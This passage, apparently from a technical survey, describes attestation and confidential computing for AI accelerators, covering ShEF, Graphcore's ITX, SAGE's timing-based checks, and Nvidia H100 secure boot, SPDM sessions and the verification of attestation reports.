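The FPGA signs the report before the circuit is loaded. The signature proves that a genuine chip holds the right file and runs a known Security Kernel. The developer infers from the Security Kernel's published code that the kernel will load that file and then watch the debug and configuration ports so that nobody can replace the circuit during the job.

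The customer sees none of this evidence. The developer's server sends the customer a data key, along with a copy of that key encrypted under a secret inside the bitstream. The customer encrypts the data and sends it to the FPGA with the encrypted copy of the key, which only the genuine circuit can decrypt. The developer generates the data key, so it could also read the data. Zhao and colleagues accept this and advise customers to choose only developers they trust.

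A module called the Shield encrypts and authenticates everything that passes between the customer's circuit and the Shell. In tests on Amazon's F1 servers, it added almost no running time to a Bitcoin-mining circuit, which moves little data. One layer of a neural network took 1.2 to 1.35 times as long as without protection. A small complete network took 3.2 to 3.8 times as long, and a faster authentication method cut this to 2.3 times.

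Those tests assumed that boot and attestation had already succeeded. Amazon did not let Zhao and colleagues install their own boot process, so they ran that part on a small board in their laboratory, where it took 5.1 seconds from power-on to a loaded bitstream. For ShEF to work in a real cloud, the FPGA manufacturer would have to install the keys, and the cloud provider would have to let the Security Kernel start before its own Shell.

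The field stayed small in the following years. Perkins, Macht and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Trusted Execution in SoC-FPGAs*, found only 27 relevant studies from 2019 to 2024. Of the 24 that served a particular application or feature, six offered attestation, including ShEF. The only general frameworks were Keystone and HECTOR-V, which both protect programs on RISC-V processors.

### Graphcore's IPU Trusted Extensions: a job sealed in advance

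On a GPU, a hostile driver or runtime can change the sequence of kernels. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023) point out in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* that GuardNN, another design that removed the CPU from the trusted computing base, did not solve this problem. GuardNN encrypted the data, but an attacker on the CPU could still alter the schedule of instructions.

Graphcore's Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) works differently because its compiler decides in advance what each core will compute and when the cores will exchange data with one another and with the host. The compiled program fixes the whole job, and the chip can fetch its own data and run without further commands. A team from Microsoft and Graphcore used this property in the IPU Trusted Extensions (ITX), which they built in 2020 into the GC200, an IPU model with 1,472 cores and about 900 megabytes of on-chip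 memory. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) first described ITX.

The main example is a model that several parties train together without trusting one another or the host:

1. The model's developer compiles the training job on a trusted computer that is offline. The compiler produces the program and a manifest, a file that contains the program's hash and specifies which key decrypts which stream of data at each stage. The developer encrypts the program and the initial weights.
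2. Each data provider encrypts its data with a key of its own. All parties upload their packages, along with signed public values for a later key exchange.
3. The host's software asks a controller on the IPU board to create a protected environment. The controller waits for traffic to stop, switches the IPU into a trusted mode, erases the memory of the cores and measures the configuration registers. In this mode the host can reach neither the registers nor that memory. Only a reset ends the mode, and the reset erases the memory again.
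4. The controller signs an attestation report. Each party checks it and sends back its data keys, encrypted so that only this controller can read them. The parties can then go offline.
5. The controller puts the keys into encryption engines on the chip, installs a small loader on every core and starts the job.

The report contains measurements of the configuration registers, the loader and the manifest. It also contains a hash of all parties' identities, the supplier of each input, the recipients of the trained model, and the controller's fresh public value for the key exchange. This value takes the place of a nonce, because if the host replays an old report, the parties encrypt their keys for a run that is already over.

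A remote party gets a signature that covers the job as well as the platform, whereas Graviton's signed quote left out the user's program. The manifest's hash is useful only to a party who knows what went into it, so each party reviews the source script, compiles it locally and confirms that the result matches. The parties must still trust the compiler, and the chip gives no evidence about the clean room where the developer ran it.

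After that, the chip checks the job as it loads it. The program arrives in encrypted frames of up to one kilobyte, and the engines reject any altered frame. To prevent a hostile host from reordering or repeating valid frames, each frame starts with a number that combines the type of content, the chip, the core and the frame's position. The loader on each core stops the job if a frame does not have the expected number. In the full design, the cores also hash the decrypted program and the controller compares the result with the manifest. The prototype did not include this last check.

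#### The controller's keys

The controller, called the Confidential Compute Unit, is a microcontroller that serves as the hardware root of trust. When it first starts, it draws a secret from its own random number generator and stores it where later firmware cannot read it. Even the manufacturer never learns the secret. At each start, the first bootloader, which nobody can change, verifies the signature on the second, and the firmware derives three key pairs:

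- a card key, from the secret alone;
- a platform key, from the secret and the hash of the second bootloader;
- an attestation key, from the same two values and the hash of the controller's main firmware.

This is a version of the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a scheme from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. It combines secure boot with a form of measured boot in which the measurement helps determine the key. If an attacker changes the firmware, the attestation key changes too, and the new firmware cannot use the old key.

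A legitimate firmware update also changes the platform key, which makes the manufacturer's certificate for the old key useless. The manufacturer cannot compute the new key because it does not know the secret. The card key, which stays the same, signs the new platform key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate with the hash of the new firmware. The verifier combines the signature and the certificate.

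Vaswani and colleagues point out that the second bootloader has access to the card key, so a malicious one could certify a platform key under the hash of other, legitimate firmware. Only the signature check at start-up prevents such a bootloader from running. A hardened version would create both keys in the unchangeable first bootloader, but the team didn't do this in the prototype because they wanted to keep that bootloader's code simple.

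#### What it cost

The extensions took less than 1% of the chip's area and left the cores and their memory unchanged. The encryption engines match the PCIe link's speed of 32 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. Training an image classifier, ResNet-110, took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. The overhead was 58% for the smallest of the three networks tested. Setting up and ending the protected environment caused nearly all of it, and encryption during the run only 4%, so the percentage is lower for longer jobs. With protection on, the IPU still trained 13 to 17 times as fast as a 48-core virtual machine under AMD's CPU protection.

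The greater drawback was inflexibility. The parties have to prepare and encrypt everything before the job begins, which suits training on a fixed dataset but cannot work for a service that answers questions from the public. Each client of such a service needs its own key, but each encryption engine holds only 16 keys at a time, and changing them is slow. According to Vaswani and colleagues, the existing design can serve a small and mostly fixed group of clients. For a large and changing group, they propose a server inside a CPU enclave that receives the requests and re-encrypts them in batches under a few keys. This requires a trusted CPU again, but the CPU can be in another machine and only has to run a small program that does not depend on the model. The 2022 paper also sketches an online mode as future work, with the compiler and data preparation inside an enclave on the host.

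The prototype did not fully meet its own threat model. The team could not put the controller on the IPU, so it was a separate chip on the board. An attacker who probed the wires between the two could read the keys sent to the IPU. Links between IPUs carried data unencrypted, and the software supported only one IPU per board. The team planned to fix the hardware problems in later chips with a controller on the IPU and more encryption engines, but wrote that much work remained before ITX could become a product.

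Industry designs instead rely on a trusted CPU. Nvidia's H100 requires a CPU TEE, because the driver attests the GPU and opens the encrypted channel. CPU and device makers developed a standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), to connect devices to confidential virtual machines, which puts the guest operating system and drivers in the trusted computing base. TDISP needs no changes to application software and encrypts more efficiently. Wang and Oswald note that most GPU designs in research also still rely on a CPU TEE to protect the driver, although Ascend-CC, an NPU design from 2024, again excludes the whole host from the trusted computing base.

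### SAGE: timing in place of a key

ShEF and ITX depend on a secret in the accelerator, which millions of GPUs lacked. Researchers at ETH Zürich and KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, designed SAGE for Nvidia's A100, one such GPU. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) uses the GPU's speed to establish what it is running. This method, software-based attestation, comes from work on CPUs. A program computes a checksum of its own code, starting from an unpredictable challenge. The programmers make it so efficient that any altered version either gives a wrong answer or takes measurably longer.

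SAGE's verifier is an SGX enclave on the same machine as the GPU. A remote user first attests the enclave through standard SGX attestation, and the enclave then tests the GPU over the PCIe bus, where a message takes about 500 nanoseconds. SAGE needs no key on the GPU, but it still relies on the SGX signing key, and an attacker who stole that key would defeat SAGE as well as HIX.

#### Why an altered program is slower

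The enclave copies the checksum program into the GPU's memory and sends a separate challenge to each of the A100's 108 processors. Each pass through the program's loop reads one word of the program from memory and adds it to the running checksum. The current checksum determines which word the next pass reads.

Suppose an attacker has changed part of the program, perhaps to leak the key that the program will later share with the enclave. The changed words would make the checksum wrong, so the attacker keeps an intact copy and redirects reads of those words to it. The attacker can't predict which reads to redirect and has to test every address, which adds instructions to every pass.

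The extra instructions slow the program only if the GPU has no idle capacity. The program therefore starts 221,184 threads, enough to occupy every processor, and uses all of their registers. An attacker who needs one more register has to keep values in shared memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of 4. The team also wrote the loop directly in the GPU's undocumented machine code, after working out the format from samples. This loop ran more than twice as fast as the version produced by Nvidia's own tools.

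Reading from the GPU's main memory is the hardest gap to close, since the thread that asked for the data waits at least 250 cycles. The GPU hides such waits by switching to other threads, which it runs in groups of 32. Each processor can hold 64 groups and start instructions from 4 of them in each cycle. If a group has X cycles of useful work and Y cycles of waiting, the processor stays fully busy as long as

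Y ≤ X × (64/4 − 1) = 15X

A memory read with a 250-cycle wait thus needs at least 17 cycles of useful work alongside it. SAGE fills those cycles with a chain of shifts and additions. Each step depends on the one before, so an attacker cannot reorder or skip any.

An attacker can avoid address tests by running the altered program in one place and pointing all its reads at an intact copy elsewhere. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) explain in the preprint of *SAGE* that including the address of the running code in the checksum does not prevent this, because the attacker can replace the address with a constant without slowing the program. *SAGE* defends against the attack with code that modifies itself. In each pass, the program overwrites a number inside one of its own instructions with a value taken from the checksum, then executes that instruction and uses the result. An attacker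 with two copies has to make this change in both, which takes extra time in every pass.

#### The threshold and the detection tests

To set the time limit, the team ran the unaltered program 100 times. The runs took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation σ of 0.0009 seconds. They set the limit at the mean plus 2.5σ, or 0.4964 seconds. An honest GPU exceeds this limit about 0.5% of the time, and the enclave then repeats the test. To simulate an attack, they added a single instruction that does nothing. The fastest run with this instruction took 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit.

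That test used a program without self-modifying code. Ivanov and colleagues measured these versions:

| Checksum program | Instructions in the loop | Time on the GPU | Share of the GPU's peak rate | Time for the Intel CPU to check the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-modifying code | 428 | 0.494 s | 99% | 102 s |
| The same, with one instruction added | 429 | 0.498 s | 98% | 102 s |
| With self-modifying code | 8,342 | 0.131 s | 75% | 47 s |
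| With self-modifying code and an inner loop | 8,342, plus 216 in the inner loop | 12.4 s | 100% | 2,337 s |

Self-modifying code works badly on the A100 because the GPU caches recent instructions and would keep executing the old version. The only way to refresh the cache is to make the loop too long to fit in it. The processors then have to wait for instructions, which leaves a quarter of the GPU's capacity idle and available to an attacker. The inner loop uses that capacity, but the CPU then needs 39 minutes to recompute the answer, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. So no tested version both caught a single added instruction and resisted the two-copy attack while keeping the recomputation time practical. They think Nvidia could solve this by adding one instruction that clears the cache.

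The checksum also has a small chance of missing a change altogether. With 2.5 million random reads over 524,288 words, the probability that the program never reads a given word is (1 − 1/524,288)^2,500,000, or 0.85%. The paper calls this negligible, but if the enclave allows unlimited retries after a failed test, an attacker who changes one word would succeed about once in 118 attempts.

#### A shared key and random numbers

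A correct and punctual answer shows that the right program is running, but the enclave also needs a key that it shares with that program and nobody else. SAGE adapts a protocol for sensor networks called SAKE. It uses the checksum c as a secret that lasts only briefly, because for a moment nobody but the GPU could have computed it. H is a hash function, and g and p are public numbers as in any Diffie-Hellman exchange:

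1. The enclave picks a random a and computes v₀ = g^a mod p, v₁ = H(v₀) and v₂ = H(v₁). It sends v₂ as the challenge and starts its clock.
2. The GPU computes c from the challenge and picks a random r. It computes w₀ = H(c ‖ r), w₁ = H(w₀) and w₂ = H(w₁), and returns w₂ with a MAC under the key c. The enclave stops its clock.
3. The GPU picks a random b and computes k = g^b mod p. The enclave sends v₁. The GPU replies with w₁, k and a MAC on k under the key w₀.
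4. The enclave reveals v₀, and the GPU reveals r. Each side hashes what it has received and compares the result with the earlier values.
5. Both compute the same key, g^(ab) mod p.

The host relays all these messages and can eventually compute c as well, but only after the GPU has committed to w₂ within the time limit. To substitute its own k in step 3, the host would need w₀, which depends on the unrevealed r. The team confirmed with Tamarin, a tool for checking protocols, that the key stays secret, assuming c is secret for that short time.

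The values b and r have to be unpredictable to an attacker who knows all the code, but the A100 offers programs no true random number generator. SAGE obtains randomness from race conditions. Many threads write to the same memory location at once, and the order in which the writes land varies unpredictably. This yields 4 kilobytes per second, or 256 bits in about 8 milliseconds, and the output passed standard statistical tests. Those tests measure how evenly the bits are spread, so they cannot rule out that a hostile host might influence the races.

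Once the key exists, the program on the GPU accepts only commands that carry a MAC made with it. The program allocates its own memory and launches the user's kernels itself. According to the paper, the host's driver cannot read this memory. The overhead was below 5% for kernels that take longer than 14.24 milliseconds, and copying data took about 2.2 milliseconds more per gigabyte. These figures exclude encryption, which the paper leaves to the user.

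#### Which GPU answered, and for how long the answer holds

The time limit is valid only for one exact configuration, so the enclave has to know the GPU's model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. Ivanov and colleagues consider this realistic where the user or a trusted cloud provider manages the hardware, and they assume that software cannot change the configuration. That assumption is doubtful for clock speed, because Wang and Oswald describe attacks that exploit software control over a GPU's voltage and frequency. A GPU that runs faster than the enclave expects has time to run extra instructions within the limit.

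The host could also pass the challenge to another GPU. To guard against this within the same machine, SAGE tests the GPUs from fastest to slowest and keeps control of each one, so that none is available to compute the answer for another. This works only if the enclave knows about every GPU present. To guard against a GPU elsewhere, the enclave relies on the network delay, and the paper recommends a run short enough that this delay exceeds the time limit.

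The half-second run in the experiment was far too long to rule out a faster remote GPU. A remote GPU only 1% faster would save about 5 milliseconds, and a message can cross a data centre and return in well under 1 millisecond. If the round trip takes 0.1 milliseconds and the remote GPU is twice as fast, the run must last less than 0.2 milliseconds. One added instruction lengthened the experimental run by 0.7% on average, which would be about 1.5 microseconds in a run that short, so the enclave's timing would have to be steady to around a microsecond. The shortest run that Ivanov and colleagues report lasted 131 milliseconds.

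The two versions of the paper also assume different attackers. In the 2022 preprint, the attacker has physical access to the machine but not to the inside of the GPU chip, and the GPU's driver and runtime are trusted. The 2023 version covers remote attackers who can change any software on the host, including the driver, but not the hardware. It gives little protection to a hospital that distrusts the owner of a data centre, because the owner could install a faster GPU.

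SAGE checks code only when it loads. The checksum program launches the user's kernels directly, so the host has no chance to swap them. After they finish, the user has to repeat the test before running anything else. SAGE does not record which path a kernel takes, so it would miss an attack that exploits a bug in a correctly loaded kernel. Control-flow attestation addresses this problem. A kernel that leaves part of the GPU idle gives an attacker room to run code beside it, so the paper requires users to write kernels that occupy the whole chip.

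By the time the final paper appeared, Nvidia had announced the H100, which has its own key and attestation. Ivanov and colleagues argued that software-based attestation could still serve as a second layer, since researchers have broken hardware schemes before. They also suggested that GPU makers design the checksum program, because only the makers know their chips well enough to be sure that no faster version exists.

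## 2022 to 2026: Secure boot and device keys in accelerators on sale

SAGE had to time a checksum because Nvidia's A100 had no key that could identify it. The H100, from the next generation (Hopper), has such a key and works with a confidential virtual machine (CVM) on the CPU.

Nvidia had been adding the necessary parts for several generations. According to Nvidia's overview, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the V100 authenticated its firmware and the T4 also encrypted it. The Ampere generation, which includes the A100, added a separate chip that checks whether the firmware is still valid.

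The overview leaves out much of how the H100 starts. A developer who asked on Nvidia's forum how two of the GPU's security components work was told that Nvidia does not document them further (*About CE and SEC2*). Most of what outsiders know comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they added logging to Nvidia's open-source drivers, loaded modified libraries to observe the closed-source ones, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. They could see the messages between the driver and the GPU, but not what happened inside the chip.

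### Four processors, started in order

In a 2024 forum thread, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, an Nvidia engineer gave the GPU's startup order. If the product has a separate chip on the circuit board, that chip starts first. Three processors inside the GPU follow: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2. The GSP manages the GPU's resources for the driver, and SEC2 decrypts and verifies incoming data and commands.

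| Code that starts | Who checks its signature | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | The separate chip, if present, and the FSP's own boot ROM | Nvidia engineer |
| First GSP firmware (GSP-FMC) | The FSP | Linux kernel documentation, and driver messages that Gu and colleagues recorded |
| Main GSP firmware (GSP-RM) | GSP-FMC | The same |
| SEC2 firmware | Not public | The engineer's order has the GSP start SEC2, but gives no details |

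The separate chip is Microchip's CEC1736, which Nvidia calls an external root of trust. It controls the flash memory that holds the firmware and decides which updates may go into it. The FSP's boot ROM, which is part of the GPU, then checks the same firmware again. An attacker who bypasses the CEC1736 by tampering with the wiring, a weakness that the Caliptra specification describes in separate security chips, still has to get past the ROM. The engineer considers the external chip the more fundamental root because it starts first. The Linux kernel documentation's page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* calls the FSP the GPU's internal root of trust.

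The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power and finishes its own boot before the driver loads. The driver then starts the GSP:

1. The driver puts the two GSP firmware images in ordinary system memory, which the host can read and change.
2. It sends the FSP a message with the address of GSP-FMC, a SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature.
3. The FSP copies GSP-FMC, verifies its signature and lets it run.
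4. GSP-FMC reserves memory on the GPU, copies GSP-RM into it and verifies that too.
5. GSP-FMC points the processor at the start of GSP-RM.

In steps 3 and 4, the image is copied before it is checked. If the FSP checked the image while it was still in system memory, the host could replace it between the check and the launch.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so a hostile host could sign altered firmware with its own key and enclose that key. Besides verifying the signature, the FSP must therefore check that the key is Nvidia's, for example against a hash stored in the chip, but the kernel documentation does not describe this step.

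Gu and colleagues could not observe how SEC2 starts. In their earlier preprint, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), they speculated that the GSP checks Nvidia's signature on SEC2's firmware using a public key stored in the chip. The 2026 version drops this suggestion and describes the boot sequence as opaque.

The boot chain also changes between generations. On Ampere GPUs, it began with SEC2's boot ROM and went on to load the GSP's firmware. According to the kernel documentation, SEC2 plays no part in this on Hopper or its successor, Blackwell. However, Gu and colleagues found signs in Nvidia's driver that from Blackwell on, the GSP can also start through SEC2. Both accounts may be correct if Blackwell has two routes, since the documentation covers nova-core, a different driver that uses the FSP.

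### Nvidia's three accounts of which processor signs

Nvidia's sources differ on which processor signs the attestation report. At the company's GTC conference in 2023, Phil Rogers of Nvidia and Antoine Delignat-Lavaud of Microsoft said the FSP performs attestation, while Nvidia's patents assign it to SEC2. The engineer in the forum thread named the GSP, which has one partition to handle messages and another to sign them.

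Gu and colleagues favour SEC2 and suggest that Nvidia moved the function from one processor to another as the design evolved, but parts of their paper point to the GSP. They report that the certificate for the chip's identity key corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that only SEC2 can read that key.

They argue that the answer makes no difference to security because users have to trust all of these processors anyway. This is true for a remote user, who checks the same signature and certificates in each case. The answer matters more to someone judging how easily an attacker could steal the signing key. GSP-RM handles many kinds of request from the driver; the team extracted 1,588 command types from Nvidia's development kit. A bug in that code would be more dangerous if the signing key were on the same processor.

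### The fused key and the key derived from firmware

The H100 has two signing keys. The identity key is an elliptic-curve key pair unique to each GPU, and Nvidia burns the private half into the chip's fuses. Nvidia certifies the public half, and the certificate chains to the company's root certificate. Nertney writes that Nvidia keeps the public keys and destroys all copies of the private keys during manufacturing. This implies copies exist outside the chip for a time, so users have to trust Nvidia's factory process. Graphcore avoided this problem on the IPU by having the controller generate its own secret.

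The identity key does not sign attestation reports. It signs a certificate for a second key, the attestation key, which signs the reports. Gu and colleagues describe how the GPU derives this key by mixing its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware. In outline:

attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

F is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same key, so the GPU can recompute the key at each full reset.

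As with DICE on the IPU, altered firmware cannot sign with the genuine version's key. In the earlier example, the same chip would have different attestation keys when running versions 2.0 and 2.1. An attacker who breaks into version 2.0 and copies its key cannot calculate the key for 2.1, because that requires the fused secret.

The attacker could still sign a forged report with the stolen key, listing the measurement of version 2.1, and present it with the key's old certificate. To catch this, the verifier must be able to tell that the certificate belongs to version 2.0. ShEF made this possible by putting the firmware's hash in the certificate. If the key's certificate does not identify the firmware, the manufacturer can only revoke the chip's identity certificate, which makes the whole chip untrusted.

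The key derivation may not cover all the firmware. Gu and colleagues refer only to "specific firmware measurements" and say the GPU derives the key after loading GSP-FMC. This suggests that GSP-FMC is one of the inputs and that GSP-RM, which loads later, may not be. If so, a change in GSP-RM would not change the key and would appear only in the report's measurements.

### Closing the host's access

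The host's hypervisor, which the user does not trust, turns the H100's confidential mode on and off. The H100 can run with protection off, with protection on, or in a developer mode that keeps the encryption but allows access to performance counters. These counters could reveal what a program is doing, so full protection disables them. Because the host could choose the wrong mode, the user has to learn the mode from the attestation report.

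The setting is stored on the card and takes effect only after a reset. During the reset, the GPU blocks access to its memory until it has erased the contents. The firmware also clears the registers and on-chip memory, then configures a firewall. If a host switches protection off in the middle of a job, the job's data is therefore erased before the host can read it. HETEE's designers had tried to clear GPUs from outside and found that they couldn't do so completely without the vendor's help, which the H100's firmware provides.

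Nvidia's sources also differ on which processor makes the switch, with the patents again naming SEC2 and the 2023 talk naming the FSP. The Linux kernel documentation supports the talk, since it lists confidential mode among the settings that software can query and change through the FSP.

Once the mode is on, the GPU sets aside most of its memory, 90% in the preprint's example, as a protected region that the host cannot read or write. The GPU also disables the debugging port, hides most of its control registers, and limits the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health.

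Normally, the host reaches these registers through a 16-megabyte window of addresses called BAR0. Gu and colleagues tested the restriction with a program that read the whole window in steps of four bytes, or about 4.2 million reads:

| Result of the read | Protection off | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

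The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. Both versions of the study report these figures, but the preprint describes scanning two H100s, one in each mode, and the 2026 paper describes scanning one H100 in both modes. If the 2026 description is right, differences between two cards cannot explain the result.

A zero could mean that the firewall is hiding a register or that there is no register at that address. Nvidia leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the card, but does not publish what most of them do. Gu and colleagues therefore could not tell whether any of the 1,042 were dangerous, and asked Nvidia to explain them. The scan only read the registers, so it did not test whether the host could still write to one that reads as zero.

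### The SPDM session and its 44 keys

The GPU cannot read the CVM's private memory, so data passes between them through a shared buffer that the host can see. The driver and the GPU therefore need secret keys, which they establish through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). This standard from the industry body DMTF lets a device identify itself, report measurements and set up an encrypted session.

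The driver in the CVM starts the session with the GSP. A Diffie-Hellman exchange gives both sides a master secret, from which they derive all the other keys. The exchange does not identify the device at the other end, so the driver also retrieves the GPU's certificates and signed report. Gu and colleagues place the key exchange before the launch of GSP-RM in one passage and after it in another, so it is unclear which firmware first holds the master secret.

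An H100 session has 44 derived keys:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies, memory transfers, notices of memory faults | 6 |
| SEC2 | The submission of work, and commands that erase memory | 6 |
| Copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU | Data transfers | 32 |

The last figure comes from eight logical copy engines with four keys each. On each engine, the driver has one key for each direction of transfer and applications have a separate pair, so an application that leaks its own keys does not expose the driver's.

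As in Graviton, AES-GCM and a message counter protect the traffic against changes and replays. The keys disappear when the GPU resets or the CVM shuts down.

Some of the traffic remains exposed. The driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP but leaves the command queue's headers readable. Gu and colleagues concluded that a hostile host could change the queue's read and write pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. According to the 2025 preprint, an attacker could find the queue in the server's memory by looking for a page whose first entry is the page's own address, because the table of the queue's addresses begins that way. SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals were also unprotected, although its signature checks may still stop forged commands. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

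Encryption also takes time. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs for the company Confidential.ai in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Each launch of a GPU program took about 12 microseconds longer than normal, and transfers between the CPU and a GPU reached only about 10 gigabytes per second because one CPU core handled each GPU's session. Language models ran 1 to 3% slower with well-configured software but 30 to 40% slower with standard software. Training on all eight GPUs took 10 to 13% longer. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that the protection works.

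### Blackwell and other makers' chips

By late 2026, Nvidia offers confidential computing on several Blackwell products, including the B200, the B300 and the RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia says each chip's fused private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host. Confidential mode on the B200 and B300 can span up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them. The next platform, Vera Rubin, extends the protection to a full rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to the abstract of a talk at CC Summit (2026), attesting all the parts of such a rack as one system is a challenge.

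AMD's MI350 series has secure boot and what AMD calls "platform-level" DICE identity and attestation, which verifies that the GPU is authentic. For the newer MI455X, a 2026 AMD product brief lists "device-level" DICE identity and attestation, runtime attestation, and encryption of memory and links. The new wording suggests that the GPU can now prove its own identity. The brief names these features but does not explain which key signs a report, what the report measures or who checks it, details a customer needs to compare the MI455X with the H100. AMD's white paper on the chip also lists a root of trust in the silicon, support for SPDM, and a TEE with trusted I/O, a protected connection between a device and a CVM. AMD invites outside reviewers to examine its hardware and firmware, according to a company security architect in *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025).

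Google uses its own accelerators, called TPUs, in Private AI Compute, a cloud service that processes data from users' phones. Google extended its Titanium security architecture to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, Trillium, and describes the platform as comparable to a typical TEE. Only attested workloads run on the trusted servers, administrators cannot access the workloads, and the servers attest to one another before exchanging user data. With Nvidia's GPUs, by contrast, a customer can check a GPU's report directly.

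Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists two roots of trust. Caliptra gives a chip package a unique identity and provides attestation, and a Titan chip sits between a machine's boot flash memory and the components that read it. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, including the TPU platform.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on servers, also uses other companies' roots of trust when it runs on Google's cloud. According to Google Cloud, Titan chips protect the boot process there, Intel's TDX protects data on the CPU, and Nvidia's confidential computing protects data on Blackwell GPUs. TDX is a trusted execution environment for the CPU, so proof about the GPU has to come from Nvidia's chip.

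### What secure boot gives a remote user

Secure boot alone gives a remote user nothing to check, because the FSP compares signatures inside the GPU and sends out no evidence that it did so. The external chip can attest itself and the contents of the flash memory, but it does so through a separate management channel, which in a cloud data centre normally belongs to the operator whom the user does not trust.

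However, secure boot does make the attestation report more reliable. The GPU's own firmware helps measure the system and produce the report, so malicious firmware could list false measurements. Secure boot prevents anyone without Nvidia's signing key from installing such firmware. According to Nertney, hardware also prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset. A measurement taken at start-up therefore still accurately describes the loaded code, although an attacker may exploit a bug in that code while it runs. This matters because, as Nvidia notes, customers typically attest a GPU only once, when they start it.

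## 2023 to 2026: The GPU's attestation report and how it is checked

Before a customer can request an H100's attestation report, the GPU checks its firmware, derives the key that signs the report and opens an encrypted session with the driver in the customer's virtual machine (VM). The customer doesn't see these steps. The report is the evidence that they happened, and someone has to check it before sending the GPU any work.

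Nvidia provides open-source software for checking the report. Its first tools, part of a package called nvTrust, were in Python. In January 2026 Nvidia released version 1.0 of their C++ successor, the Attestation SDK (NVAT). Google Cloud publishes a similar tool.

The example below follows one H100 from the request to the verdict. Its driver version (535.104.05) and VBIOS version (96.00.74.00.1a) come from a developer's log of checking a single H100, posted in the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*. The VBIOS is the firmware stored in flash memory on the card. The measurements are invented and only four characters long, whereas real ones are full-length hashes.

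### The request

The verifier starts by choosing a nonce. Nertney specifies at least 128 random bits, and the commands in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* generate 256.

In the developer's log, the verifier used a nonce the user had supplied. This option matters when the person who wants the proof is outside the VM, like the hospital that rents a GPU in someone else's data centre. If software in the VM picks the nonce, the hospital cannot tell whether the nonce is new or came with an old report. The hospital should therefore choose the nonce, send it to the VM and check that the result contains it.

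The verifier passes the nonce to NVML, Nvidia's management library, which sends the request to the driver. The driver asks the GPU for its measurements over SPDM, and the GSP returns them signed. A developer described this path in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum.

### Five certificates

The signature on the report is worth nothing until the verifier knows whose key made it. Gu and colleagues intercepted the exchange on an H100 and found a chain of five certificates:

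| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | The key that signs reports |
| Device identity | The GPU | The identity key in this chip's fuses, which signed the attestation certificate |
| Provisioner | The driver | The Nvidia authority that signed the device identity certificate |
| Model | The driver | The authority above the provisioner |
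| Root | The driver, but the verifier replaces it | Nvidia's top-level key, which signs its own certificate |

The verifier replaces the root certificate it receives with a stored copy of Nvidia's because the driver might be malicious. An attacker who put an emulator in place of the H100 and tampered with the driver could create five certificates, each correctly signed by the next, with a false root at the top. This chain fails against the stored root because the attacker does not have Nvidia's root key and so cannot sign the model certificate with it. The verifier can safely accept the model and provisioner certificates from the driver because it checks them against the stored root.

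A genuine certificate may no longer deserve trust, for example because someone has extracted the chip's key. The verifier therefore checks each certificate with Nvidia through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which a server replies that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The host carries these messages and could replay an old reply from before the revocation, so each query contains a nonce and the server signs its reply. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a reference for the results that its verifiers return, lists separate checks of the nonce and the signature. If Nvidia has only put a certificate on hold, the result includes a warning.

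The verifier also checks that the firmware identifier (FWID) in the attestation certificate matches the one in the report. This makes it harder to use an attestation key stolen from outdated firmware, because a forged report has to include the old identifier. The forgery fails only if the verifier also checks the identifier against the value for current firmware. Nvidia does not specify whether the verifier does this, or how much of the firmware the identifier covers.

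In the example, all five certificates pass, and the developer's log records successful checks of the chain and its revocation status.

### What the report contains

The verifier next checks the report's signature with the public key from the attestation certificate, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. The signed content has two main parts:

- The first part has 64 measurement records. Each contains a code for the type of measurement, its size and a hash.
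- The second is a block of metadata that identifies the GPU's driver and firmware versions.

The hashes cover the VBIOS, the chip's fuse settings and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, according to a reply in the forum thread on driver measurements. Nvidia also measures selected registers that show whether the GPU has finished setting up its confidential mode. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical because there is too much data and Nvidia could not publish an expected value for all of it. Other records cover security events and the user's policy choices.

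The GPU's report may come with a second one from the CEC1736, the separate security chip on the card. Nvidia's *Confidential Computing definitions*, which documents part of NVML, includes a field that shows whether this second report is present and gives the size of its nonce. Software in the VM can therefore receive the second report on some cards, but the definitions do not describe its contents.

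### Choosing the reference values

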